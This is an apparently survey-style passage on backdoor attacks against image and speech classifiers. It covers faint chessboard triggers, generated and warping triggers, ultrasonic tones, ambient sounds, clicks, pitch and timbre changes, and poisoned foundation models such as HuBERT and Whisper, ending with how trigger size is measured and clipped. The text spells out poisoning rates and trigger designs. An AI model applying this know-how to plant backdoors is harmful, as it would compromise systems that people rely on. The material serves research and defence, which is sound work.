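The faintest of these patterns is a chessboard with squares one pixel wide. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, raised every other pixel of CIFAR-10 images by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.3 levels out of 255. They added 1,000 altered pictures of cars to the 50,000 training images and labelled them as trucks. Across 25 models, the attack succeeded on an average of 97.4% of test images of cars, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.3 percentage points. When they took 100 pictures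 from each of the nine classes other than the target, the success rate rose to 99.0%.

Xiang and colleagues allowed pixels to take any value between 0 and 1, but ordinary image files store only whole-number levels. Saving one of their triggered images would round the change of 1.3 levels down to 1, making the trigger weaker than the one they tested. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) uses a chessboard with a change of 3 levels, which rounding would not affect. It also uses 3 levels for a second whole-image pattern, called "static", but 50 for most of its small local patterns.

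### Why a network can learn a faint pattern

A network can use a change of one or two levels, even though this is far smaller than the ordinary differences between photographs, because it can combine evidence from thousands of pixels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, worked this out for a trigger that adds +m or −m to each value in the image, following a random but fixed pattern of signs.

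Their analysis uses a simple detector that multiplies each value in the image by the trigger's sign at that position and adds up the results. In a clean image, the positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the total varies randomly around zero. The trigger shifts each value by m in the direction of its sign. Multiplying by the sign makes every change positive, so each term rises by m and the total over M values rises by m·M. The random variation of the total grows only with the square root of M, so the trigger is easier to detect in images with more values.

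If the detector's threshold is halfway between the two average totals, it recognises the trigger with probability:

1 − Q( (m/2)·√(M/C) )

Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by more than z standard deviations. C is the average squared pixel value, which is about 21,700 if all brightness levels from 0 to 255 are equally common.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the random total has a standard deviation of about 8,200. A trigger with m = 16 raises the total by about 49,000, or six standard deviations. The threshold is then three standard deviations from either average, so the detector is right about 99.9% of the time. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values and needs an m of only a little over 2 for the same accuracy. In general, quadrupling the number of values halves the trigger strength needed for a given accuracy.

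Wang and colleagues calculate much lower minimum strengths for the triggers they used, such as 2.94 levels for CIFAR-10. Those triggers repeat each random sign over a block of pixels and mirror the whole pattern, and the calculation assumes that this repetition helps the detector. That step is doubtful, because the analysis also assumes that pixels are independent, and repetition would not help this kind of detector if they were.

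In real networks with 5% of the training images poisoned, the triggers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time on CIFAR-10 with m = 4, and 97% to 99% of the time on Belgian traffic signs at 224 × 224 pixels with m = 3. These results show that networks can learn a faint random pattern. They are a poor test of the square-root rule, though, because the sign images had more than 50 times as many altered values but the chosen m was only a quarter smaller.

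Chen and colleagues' tests with glasses give some further support to the idea that triggers work better when they cover a larger area. They blended the glasses into 57 training images with λ = 0.2 and tested them at full strength. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with large purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% of the time with large black-framed reading glasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses did better because they cover more of the face, though the two pairs also differ in colour and shape.

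But the square-root rule cannot be the whole explanation. Under this rule, spreading a trigger over more pixels makes each change smaller but leaves the total L2 norm needed the same. Xiang and colleagues found that their chessboard trigger needed a norm of only 0.2, while a trigger that changed four pixels needed 0.6. The four-pixel trigger was also erratic at low strengths, which they think is because some of the randomly chosen pixels lay in parts of the image that were already noisy.

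Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, which the simple analysis leaves out. Suppose two neighbours have values of 120 and 122. A detector for a chessboard subtracts one from the other, leaving only 2, so most of the photograph cancels out of its total. A chessboard trigger raises one pixel and lowers the next, so it changes each difference by twice its strength. The detector therefore has to distinguish the trigger only from the small differences between neighbours, not from the full range of brightness. A uniform change of the same size would be much harder to detect, because photographs already differ a great deal in overall brightness.

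*Checkerboard* uses this idea to prove which pattern is best. It measures how far a pattern shifts an image relative to the natural variation among images, and models that variation by assuming that each pixel tends to resemble its four neighbours above, below and to either side. If the change to each pixel is limited and is the same in all three colours, the best pattern is exactly a one-pixel chessboard, because it makes every pair of neighbours differ as much as the limit allows. Clipping reduces this contrast where the image is already very dark or very bright, but under some further assumptions the chessboard is still best.

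The proof concerns how well the pattern stands out, not whether a network learns it in training. But the idea fits what Barni and colleagues found with their ramp. A gradual change in brightness is unusual on the black background of a digit but common in a photograph of a street.

*MM-BD* (2022) provides some evidence about how networks store such a pattern. It tests a repair that limits how strongly each neuron can respond. The repair disabled a patch backdoor but had little effect on chessboard backdoors with a change of 3 levels per pixel. According to the paper, a network learns the chessboard as moderate changes in many neurons, so limiting strong responses leaves much of the signal intact. By contrast, Gu and colleagues had found a few units that became active only when their sticker was present.

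### Triggers that vary with the image

Every trigger described so far uses one fixed pattern, except for reflections, which use a fixed list of patterns. Some attacks instead use a fixed rule to compute the pattern from each image.

One way to do this is to train a second network, a generator, that looks at an image and produces a trigger for it. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *COMBAT*, write the result as:

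x' = x + η·g(x)

Here g is the generator, whose output is between −1 and 1 for each value, and η is the largest change allowed. This has the same form as an additive trigger, except that g(x) replaces the array v and differs from image to image. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an "input-aware" attack in which one generator produces the pattern and another sets its shape and position, so the mask varies as well. Abbasi and colleagues note that nobody can copy such a trigger from one image and reuse it on another.

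A blend also changes each image differently, but anyone who knows t and λ can calculate its effect on any image with simple arithmetic. Calculating the effect of a generated trigger requires the generator itself, which may contain millions of weights.

When Huynh and colleagues trained their trigger generator only to make the attack succeed with small changes, it tended to produce noise that would fool even a model with no backdoor, as an adversarial example does. They therefore added a penalty whenever a clean model misclassified a triggered image, so that the trigger would depend on the poisoning.

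Warping needs no pattern at all. The attacker moves parts of the image by small distances, as if the picture were printed on a slightly stretched rubber sheet. If d(p) is the displacement at position p, the new image is:

x'(p) = x(p + d(p))

Even when the displacements are the same for every image, the changes in pixel values differ. In clear sky, a pixel takes its new value from a neighbour of almost the same colour, so the change isn't visible. At the edge of a wing, the same displacement can turn a white pixel blue. Tao and colleagues describe *WaNet*, the best-known attack of this kind, as changing almost the entire image while leaving it very similar to the original.

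Comparing triggered images with their originals distinguishes additive triggers, blends and warps. For an additive trigger, the change in any one image gives the added pattern v, except where clipping has occurred. For a blend, a few pairs of images are enough to find both the blending weight λ and the trigger image t. For a warp, no choice of t and λ reproduces the changes, which have opposite signs in different images and would mostly cancel in an average over many varied photographs.

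A more general description must start with the operation that creates the triggered image. Abbasi and colleagues write it as T(x; τ), where τ is the attack's settings, such as the position of a patch, the strength of a blend or the weights of a generator. Tao and colleagues likewise define a backdoor by a fixed transformation of the input, which may change different images in very different ways. This definition covers every trigger described here, but it gives a defender a much less specific target than a single pattern hidden in every attacked image.

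## Sounds inserted into speech

Most speech classifiers work on frequency measurements computed from a recording rather than on its raw samples. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and measures the energy at each frequency in every window, producing a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. The software then usually groups the frequencies into a few dozen bands, narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones, because human hearing also separates low sounds more finely. Many systems give the network the logarithm of the energy in each band. Others apply one more transform, which combines these values within each window into numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

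Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, used 40 bands and 25-millisecond windows starting every 10 milliseconds. This turns a one-second recording into a grid of about 98 × 40 numbers, which a convolutional network can process much like a small image. They describe the preparation as discarding information that doesn't help to recognise words, such as noise and voice colour. Some of that information must remain, because both noise and voice colour work as triggers.

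Researchers have mostly attacked two tasks. In keyword spotting, the classifier picks the spoken command from a short list, such as "left" or "stop", and a backdoor makes it report a command that nobody gave. The usual test set is Speech Commands. In speaker identification, the classifier picks the speaker from a fixed list of people, and a backdoor lets one person pass as another. In the related task of speaker verification, a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person, who may not appear in the training data.

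### Replacing speech and adding to it

An attacker who can edit a recording can overwrite a stretch of it, which is the closest equivalent of an image patch. The attacker can also superimpose a short sound that leaves the speech audible underneath, which is more like a semi-transparent patch. A third option is to mix a faint sound through the whole clip, which resembles whole-image noise.

Most of the attacks with added sounds superimpose or mix. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, write the operation as:

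x' = x + α·t

Here x is the speech, t is the trigger sound and α sets the trigger's volume. Xin and colleagues call α the blend ratio, but the formula adds αt to x, so at α = 0.8 the speech keeps its full amplitude and the trigger plays over it at 80% of its recorded amplitude.

When a loudspeaker plays a trigger in a room, its sound waves add to those of a person's voice at the microphone. The trigger can drown out the speech but can't remove it, whereas a sticker blocks the camera's view of whatever is behind it. Only an attacker who can edit the recording can replace the speech.

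A spectrogram resembles a picture only to a limited extent, because moving a pattern sideways changes only when the sound occurs, while moving it upwards makes the sound higher. Some researchers have nevertheless stamped an image-style pattern of pixels straight onto the spectrogram. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes this attack in a comparison and reports that it worked on 94.6% of clips after 450 poisoned examples. But as Xin and colleagues point out, the attack is hard to carry out on a model in use. The attacker would have to alter the spectrogram inside the system or find a sound that produces the same pattern.

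Timing an audio trigger is a bigger practical problem than placing a trigger in an image. An attacker who plays a sound near a microphone seldom knows when the recording will start or when the person being recorded will speak. The trigger may fall before a word, on top of it or partly outside the clip.

The sampling rate also limits which frequencies a trigger can use, because a recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate. Speech Commands is recorded at 16,000 samples a second, so it holds nothing above 8 kHz, while people can hear up to about 20 kHz. A recording at 44,100 samples a second reaches 22 kHz, so it can include sounds too high for people to hear.

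### Position and duration

In their study of average pooling, Koffas and colleagues tested a plain 7 kHz tone, close to the highest frequency that Speech Commands recordings can contain. The tone lasted 0.15 seconds, or 2,400 of the clip's 16,000 samples, and they placed it at the beginning, middle or end. With the larger of their two convolutional networks, the attack worked only if the tone was in the same place in training and testing. When they replaced some of the later layers with an average over the whole grid, the tone worked in all three places, although the same change had hardly helped with image patches.

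Averaging did not reliably help with sound either. In the smaller network, it removed 92% of the parameters, and with 30 keywords the attack then failed even when the tone stayed in its training position. With ten keywords, averaging made the tone more effective in new positions but less effective in the original one. Koffas and colleagues conclude that triggers rarely work regardless of position, because the network has to be large enough to learn the tone from a few examples. Averaging changed both the size and the structure of the networks, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

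The ultrasonic attack in *Can You Hear It?* used a 21 kHz tone lasting between 20 milliseconds and one second as its trigger. The researchers converted the Speech Commands recordings to 44,100 samples a second so that they could contain the tone. They then trained two convolutional networks and an LSTM, a network that processes windows of audio in order and carries information forward from one to the next. They repeated each experiment 15 times.

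Even the 20-millisecond tone, placed in the middle of the clip, gave almost perfect attack success on both convolutional networks once the training data contained 200 poisoned clips. The researchers used at most 80 in their comparisons on these networks so that differences between triggers would show. Eighty clips made up 0.59% of the training data with ten keywords and 0.21% with thirty.

Success rose roughly in line with the tone's duration until it approached 100%. Tones of a quarter of a second or more worked well with only 20 poisoned clips, and their position made little difference. For shorter tones, the effect of position depended on the network. In the smaller convolutional network, tones in the middle of the clip worked worst, apparently because they overlapped with the spoken word. The LSTM was harder to attack, and tones at the end of the clip worked best.

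The overlap is surprising because speech recorded at the original rate contains no frequencies near 21 kHz. A likely explanation is the last step of the preparation, which computes the MFCCs. Each MFCC combines all the frequency bands, so a loud vowel changes the same coefficients as the tone does.

Splitting a short tone into five pieces and spreading them over the clip made it more effective in the smaller convolutional network and the LSTM. In the larger convolutional network, this helped only with a 20-millisecond tone. Koffas and colleagues attribute the gain to the trigger reaching more windows. A single 20-millisecond tone overlaps four or five windows, while the same tone split into five four-millisecond pieces overlaps about 14.

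The attack depends on the higher sampling rate. Xin and colleagues tried a 21 kHz trigger on Speech Commands at 16,000 samples a second, a rate commonly used to record speech, and it succeeded on only 14.6% of clips with a convolutional network and 2.5% with an LSTM. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that a filter that removes everything above the range of human hearing would also stop the attack, and that their trigger starts with a faint click that is audible at high volume.

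### Everyday sounds

An attacker can instead use a sound that people hear but ignore. Xin and colleagues added rain, a whistle and a bird call to clips of ten keywords from Speech Commands. When the sound lasted for the whole clip and was in 5% of the training data, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on a convolutional network and between 96% and 100% of the time on an LSTM. Compared with a clean model, accuracy on clean clips stayed within about one percentage point for the convolutional network and fell by up to two points for the LSTM. Random noise worked just as well, with almost 100% attack success on both networks.

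They then varied one property of the rain at a time:

| Property of the rain trigger | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 2%: above 90% success | 5%: close to 100% |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds: above 90% | 0.8 seconds: close to 100% |
| Volume (α) | 0.1: above 85% | 0.8: close to 100% |

An α of 0.1 makes the rain 20 decibels quieter than in the original recording. Its loudness relative to the speech also depends on how loud that recording was, so the same α can produce a faint trigger in one study and an obvious one in another. The method also starts each sound at the first sample of the clip, so the result for 0.1 seconds applies to a short burst at the start and may not hold for a burst at an arbitrary moment.

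The attack also worked without changing any labels. With 1,000 poisoned clips, or 5% of the data, this clean-label version succeeded more than 90% of the time on the convolutional network, though the LSTM needed more poisoned clips.

Ordinary rain can set off the backdoor without anyone playing the sound. Xin and colleagues consider this an advantage, but for many attackers it would be a drawback, because they can't choose the moment and the owner may well notice a voice assistant that reports the same command whenever it rains. They partly concede this when they note that common sounds are easier to use but also easier to detect.

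### Clicks and loudness in speaker recognition

Studies that control loudness usually state it as a signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the speech relative to the power of the trigger:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10·log₁₀(speech power / trigger power)

When the speech-to-trigger ratio is 0 decibels, the speech and the trigger have equal power. At 10 decibels the speech has ten times the power of the trigger, and at −3 decibels the trigger has about twice the power of the speech. The ratio gives the trigger's strength only relative to the speech, so it isn't enough by itself to determine the trigger's L2 norm.

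Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, used clicks from objects such as pens, keyboards and computer mice as triggers. They superimposed each 220-millisecond click at a random point in the recording. Their classifier identified 5,994 speakers from VoxCeleb2, a large collection of speech from online videos. To attack one target speaker, they poisoned a fifth of the recordings of 250 other people, or 0.85% of the training data.

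When the click was as loud as average speech in both training and testing, 97.5% of attempted impersonations succeeded. Clean accuracy was 92.1%, almost exactly the same as without the backdoor. Unlike the fixed 7 kHz tone, the click's random position seems to have caused no difficulty, because the training recordings contained the click at many different points.

A second set of models trained on clicks whose loudness varied by up to 3 decibels in either direction. The attack worked better with louder clicks, succeeding 84.8% of the time when the click was 3 decibels quieter than the speech, 90.3% at equal loudness and 93.3% when it was 3 decibels louder. (The paper counts a louder trigger as a higher signal-to-noise ratio, the reverse of the definition above.) But at equal loudness, the model trained on varied clicks did seven percentage points worse than the one trained at a fixed level,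 so making the attack tolerate different volumes reduced its success, at least with one target.

Fortier and colleagues also planted several backdoors at once, each with its own click and target speaker. Average success at equal loudness fell from 97.5% with one target to 83.7% with five, 75.4% with twenty and 66.0% with fifty. Part of the last drop may have occurred because each click had fewer poisoned recordings, about 400 compared with about 1,000 in the other cases.

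The network rarely confused one click with another. But when the researchers used a single click for all twenty targets, the network chose the intended target only 5.1% of the time, about one in twenty, and one of the other nineteen 94.7% of the time. It had learned to detect the click, but nothing in the recording indicated which of the twenty labels to give.

Speaker verification was much harder to attack. The person the attacker wants to impersonate isn't in the training data, so the attacker has to use the most similar training speaker as a stand-in. For the twenty targets already chosen, the attack's success rate was mostly below 20%. It exceeded 90% for several of the most closely matched pairs, but such close matches were rare and some of them also failed.

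### Playing the trigger through the air

Nearly all the figures so far come from tests in which software added the trigger to an audio file. A trigger played aloud passes through a loudspeaker, which may reproduce some frequencies poorly, then through a room that adds echoes, then through a microphone with its own limits.

*Can You Hear It?* reports a test of its ultrasonic trigger on a phone with a backdoored keyword-spotting app. The test used the paper's strongest settings, a one-second tone and 80 poisoned clips, with the tone played from a laptop and from cheap home-cinema speakers. In a silent room, the laptop set off the backdoor reliably only when the phone was right next to it. The cinema speakers succeeded more than 80% of the time at distances up to a metre. When someone spoke a command, however, the tone was too weak to override it.

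The test shows that an attacker can insert a command into silence, which could be harmful enough, but not that they can change what a person said. Koffas and colleagues believe stronger equipment would make the attack more effective. This is plausible, since the attack worked better when the user spoke quietly or stood further from the phone.

Xin and colleagues report high attack success with cicada song as the trigger. They tested the attack on recordings of people speaking while cicadas sang, and their poisoned training data came from the same kind of recording. The network therefore learned the trigger as a microphone picks it up, which made the task easier than if it had learned the sound from clean digital files.

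In the most thorough test of played triggers, *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (October 2026), Yun, Ronen and Sharif attacked two larger models, HuBERT and WavLM. Developers download these general-purpose speech models and adapt them to their own tasks. The attacker doesn't know what those tasks will be and so can't choose a target label. Instead, Yun and colleagues retrained the model so that any recording with the trigger produced nearly the same internal numbers, whatever the person said, which leaves a classifier built on the model with almost no information to tell those recordings apart.

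The triggers were a siren, a barking dog, a flute and an oboe, superimposed on the speech at random times. When a siren was added digitally at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the accuracy of a keyword classifier built on the backdoored HuBERT fell from 94.3% to 28.0%, and that of a speaker-identification classifier fell from 76.9% to 0.7%. The siren alone explains little of this, because the same classifiers built on a clean HuBERT still scored 93.3% and 79.1% with the siren playing. These accuracy losses include every wrong answer, so they can't be compared with attack success rates, which count only one chosen wrong answer.

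The researchers played the siren aloud only when testing transcription, where the model writes down everything a person says, and not when testing the keyword and speaker classifiers. They used 204 recordings, with a microphone one metre from the loudspeaker. The backdoored model got more than 80% of words wrong, whether one loudspeaker played the speech and siren together or two played them from opposite sides. A clean model got about 25% wrong under the same conditions. The backdoor therefore still worked when the siren was played aloud, but the siren was about as loud as the speech in this test, which is louder than in most of the digital tests.

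Yun and colleagues also varied the siren's level in digital tests of transcription. When they trained the backdoor with a siren at 10 decibels, a siren at that level made 98.4% of words wrong, but a quieter one at 20 decibels, with a tenth of the power, made only 53.7% wrong. Training with the quieter siren made the backdoor less dependent on volume. The quieter siren then made 93.4% of words wrong, and the louder one 88.2%.

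An audio trigger can also depend on the order of its sounds, which has no equivalent in a patch. In another transcription test, the trigger was a beep followed by a bark. The backdoored model got 81.9% of words wrong when the beep came first and 12.5%, close to its normal error rate, when the bark came first.

*Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) likewise used environmental sounds as triggers in Whisper, another large transcription model.

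### Changing the speech itself

In some attacks, the attacker changes a property of the speech, such as its pitch, instead of adding a separate sound. The network learns to associate the changed property with the target label. These triggers resemble image warping more than a patch or a blend, because the change to each sample depends on the whole recording.

In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used raised pitch as a trigger. To raise a recording by n semitones, they multiplied its frequencies by 2^(n/12), so five semitones raise a 200 Hz voice to about 267 Hz. They poisoned 1% of the clips in a ten-keyword task and tested four networks. Attack success ranged from 5% to 38% with a rise of one semitone, 46% to 79% with three, and 82% to 89% with seven.

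The weak result for one semitone makes sense because the network never receives the original recording for comparison, and a slightly raised voice sounds like another speaker's ordinary voice. Only a large shift takes most voices outside the normal range, and it also distorts the speech.

Cai and colleagues therefore combined a pitch shift of five semitones with a short high-pitched sound, inserted at the loudest part of each clip so that the speech would mask it. Attack success rose from 73–86% to 90–96%. Training with the added sound also made the network rely less on the shift. When they left the sound out at test time, the shift succeeded on 65% of clips, compared with 86% for a network of the same type trained on the shift alone.

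Timbre is what makes two people's voices sound different when they say the same words at the same pitch. Cai and colleagues used a voice-conversion model to give the poisoned clips the timbre of one chosen speaker, and their attack success rates ranged from 92% to almost 100%. In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) converted only part of each clip and reached 97% to 99%. Whether they converted the beginning, middle or end made no statistically significant difference.

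Yao and colleagues changed the rhythm of the speech. They found the part of each clip that contains speech, doubled or halved its length by repeating or merging slices of the spectrogram, and used a neural network called a vocoder to turn the result back into sound. They then added silence at both ends to restore the original duration. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on four keyword classifiers, with 250 to 300 poisoned clips.

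These networks may not have learned rhythm. Unlike the clean clips, every poisoned clip had passed through the vocoder and had pure digital silence at its ends, and a network could use either difference as a shortcut. Clips that went through the same processing with their rhythm unchanged would settle the question, but the main comparison has none. The same doubt applies to converted timbre, since a voice-conversion model can also leave traces.

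Other attacks use sound effects as triggers. *Hidden in Plain Sound* describes an earlier attack based on reverberation, which adds fading echoes, and chorus, which makes one voice sound like several. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have also used the emotional tone of a voice and the acoustics of a particular room. Room acoustics usually interfere with triggers played aloud, but in this attack they are the trigger.

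Three of these papers compare altered speech with added sounds, and their results differ on which works better. All three used keywords from Speech Commands. The table shows attack success for one network from each paper, with the number of poisoned clips in brackets where reported.

| Trigger | Cai and colleagues (1% poisoned) | Yao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short noise | 96.4% | 92.6% (400) | 95.3% (550) |
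| Music or other background sound | 99.9% | 92.5% (550) | 94.3% (450) |
| Ultrasonic tone | 99.3% | 93.3% (550) | 95.4% (400) |
| Raised pitch with a masked sound | 95.8% | 99.9% (400) | 97.1% (350) |
| Converted timbre | 97.6% | 98.1% (350) | 99.1% (300) |
| Stretched rhythm | Not tested | 99.5% (250) | Not tested |

Background sound was the most effective trigger in Cai and colleagues' tests and the least effective in the other two papers. The papers used different networks and measured success differently. Cai and colleagues fixed the poisoning rate, while the other two papers report the highest success they reached. The two papers that agree are not fully independent, because Wenhan Yao is an author of both. The high results for ultrasound presumably depend on a raised sampling rate, given Xin and colleagues' results without one.

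The clearer advantage of altered speech is that people find it less suspicious. Cai and colleagues asked ten people whether five clips from each attack sounded natural. The listeners judged all the clips with converted timbre natural, along with 98% of those with raised pitch, but none of those with short noise, background sound or sound effects. They also judged every ultrasonic clip natural, although the tone is clearly visible on a spectrogram. The listeners did not know the speakers. Someone who did would presumably notice a converted voice, and speaker-verification software can also detect the change.

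In all these attacks, somebody has to process the recording before the classifier receives it. Krčo and colleagues removed that step in October 2026 by using a particular person's natural voice as the trigger. They attacked larger models that transcribe speech or respond to it, including Whisper, so the results don't directly apply to keyword or speaker classifiers. They first trained each model to distinguish speakers more clearly, then to replace everything the target person said with a fixed phrase. The training used two minutes of the target's real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech.

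In the main test, one actor's voice set off the backdoor in 90.2% of new recordings with a medium-sized version of Whisper and 97.0% with another transcription model, Parakeet. Other people's voices set it off in 1.7% of recordings with Whisper and 0% with Parakeet. The main target was a favourable case, as the Whisper backdoor succeeded in only 50% to 68% of attempts with four other actors. Voices similar to the target's could also set it off by accident, in up to 10.9% of recordings for one actor.

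The trigger runs through everything the person says, so timing no longer matters. Poor sound reduced success with the main target only moderately, from 90.2% to 81.4% with background noise at 10 decibels and to 83.5% with mild reverberation. Limiting the sound to the range of a telephone line, 300 to 3,400 Hz, reduced it to an average of 53.2% over three training runs. The standard deviation was 49 percentage points, so the backdoor probably survived almost intact in some runs and nearly disappeared in others.

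## Bounding a trigger in L2 norm and clipping it to valid values

Researchers need a single number for the size of a trigger to compare a white square with faint stripes, or to limit both to the same strength. They usually calculate the norm of the perturbation, which is the triggered input minus the original. They use several norms, which can rank the same two triggers in opposite orders.

### Four ways to measure a perturbation

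Suppose a trigger changes four pixel values by 3, 0, −4 and 0 levels.

| Norm | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Count the entries that are not zero | 2 |
| L1 | Add up the sizes of the entries | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| L2 | Take the square root of the sum of squares | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| L∞ | Take the size of the largest entry | 4 |

L0 suits patches, which change a few pixels by any amount. L∞ suits stripes and chessboards, which change almost every pixel by a little. L2 lies between them and suits triggers whose changes vary a lot in size, such as warps. Tao and colleagues sort published image attacks in much this way, with patches under L0, warping under L2, and blends, reflections and stripes under L∞. For blends, they apply L∞ to the mask, so it measures the mixing ratio rather than the largest change to a pixel. They place no published image attack under L1, which measures the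 total change. They do use L1 to search for triggers that already work on models without a planted backdoor, but there they limit the change to an image's frequencies instead of its pixels.

If a trigger changes k values by the same amount a, its L0 norm is k, its L1 norm is k·a, its L2 norm is a·√k and its L∞ norm is a. A white 3 × 3 square on the black corner of a digit changes nine values by 1 on the 0 to 1 scale, so its L2 norm is 3. A chessboard pattern that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 3/255 has an L2 norm of 0.65. The chessboard changes about 340 times as many values as the square, but its L2 norm is less than a quarter as large.

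Norms also depend on the pixel scale. An L2 norm of 0.75 on the 0 to 1 scale is about 191 on the 0 to 255 scale. The norms of image triggers below use the 0 to 1 scale unless given in levels.

### Rescaling and clipping

To keep a trigger v within an L2 limit ε, a researcher calculates its norm and, if the norm is too large, shrinks every entry by the same factor:

v ← v · ε / ‖v‖₂, if ‖v‖₂ > ε

With an L2 limit of 2.5 levels, the perturbation (3, 0, −4, 0) has twice the permitted norm, so it is halved to (1.5, 0, −2, 0). This step, which papers call projection, makes the pattern fainter but keeps its shape. Projection to an L∞ limit reduces only the entries whose magnitude exceeds the limit. A limit of 3 would give (3, 0, −3, 0), which is a slightly different pattern.

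A small trigger can still push a bright pixel above the maximum or a dark one below zero, so the next step is clipping:

x' = clip(x + v, 0, 1) = max(0, min(1, x + v))

Clipping can't enlarge the perturbation if the original image is valid. If x + v is above 1, clipping replaces it with 1, so the change becomes 1 − x, which is smaller than v but not negative. The same applies to values below 0. Each entry of the perturbation therefore stays the same or moves towards zero, and none of the four norms can rise. The argument fails if the original is invalid, since clipping a value of 1.1 changes it by −0.1 even without a trigger.

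How much clipping shrinks the trigger depends on the image. Adding 12 levels to a pixel at 250 gives 262, which clipping reduces to 255, a change of only 5. A pixel at 100 changes by the full 12. If the trigger adds 12 levels to each of 100 values, its L2 norm is 120 levels before clipping. In an image where half of those values are at 250 and the rest are at 100, clipping reduces the norm to about 92. In a completely white image, the norm falls to zero because every value is already at the maximum.

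Clipping also changes the pattern's shape. If a trigger adds 12 to each of two pixels and clipping reduces one change to 5, the perturbation (12, 12) becomes (12, 5), which points about 22 degrees away from the original direction. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) describes both effects, a shorter perturbation and a changed direction, in adversarial examples.

Clipping changes a perturbation's shape in a way that partly reflects the image it is added to. Where the original pixel is already at its maximum, the clipped perturbation can only be zero or negative, so an image of the perturbation starts to resemble the original photograph. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) leaves its adversarial examples unclipped for this reason.

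### Rescaling before or after clipping

If a researcher rescales first and then clips, ε is an upper limit, and the perturbation in a particular image may be much smaller. This doesn't suit an experiment that needs the same size of change in every image. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, show how to find the scale η that gives exactly the desired norm after clipping:

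‖clip(x + η·v, 0, 1) − x‖₂ = ε

Scaling up the trigger compensates for clipping but also causes more of it, so researchers used to approach the right scale η by repeated trial. Rauber and Bethge showed how to compute it directly. Each value's squared change grows in proportion to η² until the value reaches its limit, then stays constant. The squared norm is therefore piecewise linear in η². Their algorithm sorts the values by the η at which they reach their limits, finds the segment that contains ε² and solves for η.

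Consider two pixels at 250 and 100, with a trigger that adds 12 levels to each:

| Method | Change at 250 | Change at 100 | L2 norm in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping (invalid image) | 12 | 12 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary clipping | 5 | 12 | 13.0 |
| Scale chosen to restore the norm after clipping | 5 | 16.2 | 17.0 |

The extra strength has to go to the pixel that can still change without being clipped. If an image has too little room for change overall, no scaling of the trigger can reach the desired norm. For example, a brightening trigger cannot change a white image.

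Another option is to clip a strong trigger first and then shrink the resulting change. The final image is always valid because it lies between two valid images. But this method, like that of Rauber and Bethge, can scale the trigger differently for each image. Rescaling first helps a backdoor because the attacker adds the same v to every image, so the pattern the network has to learn varies only where clipping occurs.

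### What a limit allows on a small image

If a trigger changes k values equally, an L2 limit of ε allows each to change by up to ε/√k. The table shows this maximum change in levels out of 255 for a 32 × 32 colour image, assuming that no pixel needs clipping.

| Where the change goes | Values changed | Levels per value at ε = 0.75 | Levels per value at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 3 | 110 | 14.7 |
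| A 2 × 2 patch | 12 | 55 | 7.4 |
| Every other pixel | 1,536 | 4.9 | 0.65 |
| The whole image | 3,072 | 3.5 | 0.46 |

An L2 limit of 0.75 allows a clearly altered patch or a very faint change to the whole image. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested a certified training method on three triggers, each with a norm of 0.1: one pixel in the middle of the image, four pixels, and fixed noise blended over the whole image. On CIFAR-10, the noise changes a typical pixel value by less than half an intensity level.

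The same L2 limit is stricter in a larger image, so limits from datasets with different image sizes are not directly comparable. A norm of 0.75 spread evenly changes each value by 0.49 levels in a 224 × 224 colour image, compared with 3.5 levels in a 32 × 32 one. The scattered CIFAR-10 trigger of Wang, Zhao and colleagues changes about 2,300 values by 4 levels, which gives a norm of about 0.76. Their trigger for large traffic-sign images changes values by only 3 levels, but it covers almost 125,000 of them and has a norm of about 4.2.

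### Rounding and normalisation

Saving an image rounds its values to whole levels, so a change of 0.46 levels in every value would disappear. In a saved 32 × 32 colour image, a perturbation with a norm of 0.1 can change at most 650 of the 3,072 values, each by one level.

Unlike clipping, rounding can enlarge a perturbation. A change of 0.6 levels in every value has a norm of 0.13, but rounding increases it to one level, with a norm of 0.22. Researchers who want a strict limit on saved images therefore have to check the norm after rounding.

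Many networks also normalise their input by subtracting an average μ from each colour and dividing by a standard deviation σ. The average cancels when the original image is subtracted from the triggered one:

(x + v − μ)/σ − (x − μ)/σ = v/σ

If normalisation divides every colour channel by a standard deviation σ of 0.25, a trigger with an L2 norm of 0.75 has a norm of 3 when it reaches the network. If normalisation also subtracts a mean μ of 0.5 before dividing, the valid range changes from 0 to 1 into −2 to 2. Clipping the normalised values to the range 0 to 1 would then set every value below the mean to the mean. A stated norm is therefore ambiguous unless the paper says whether it applies before or after normalisation.

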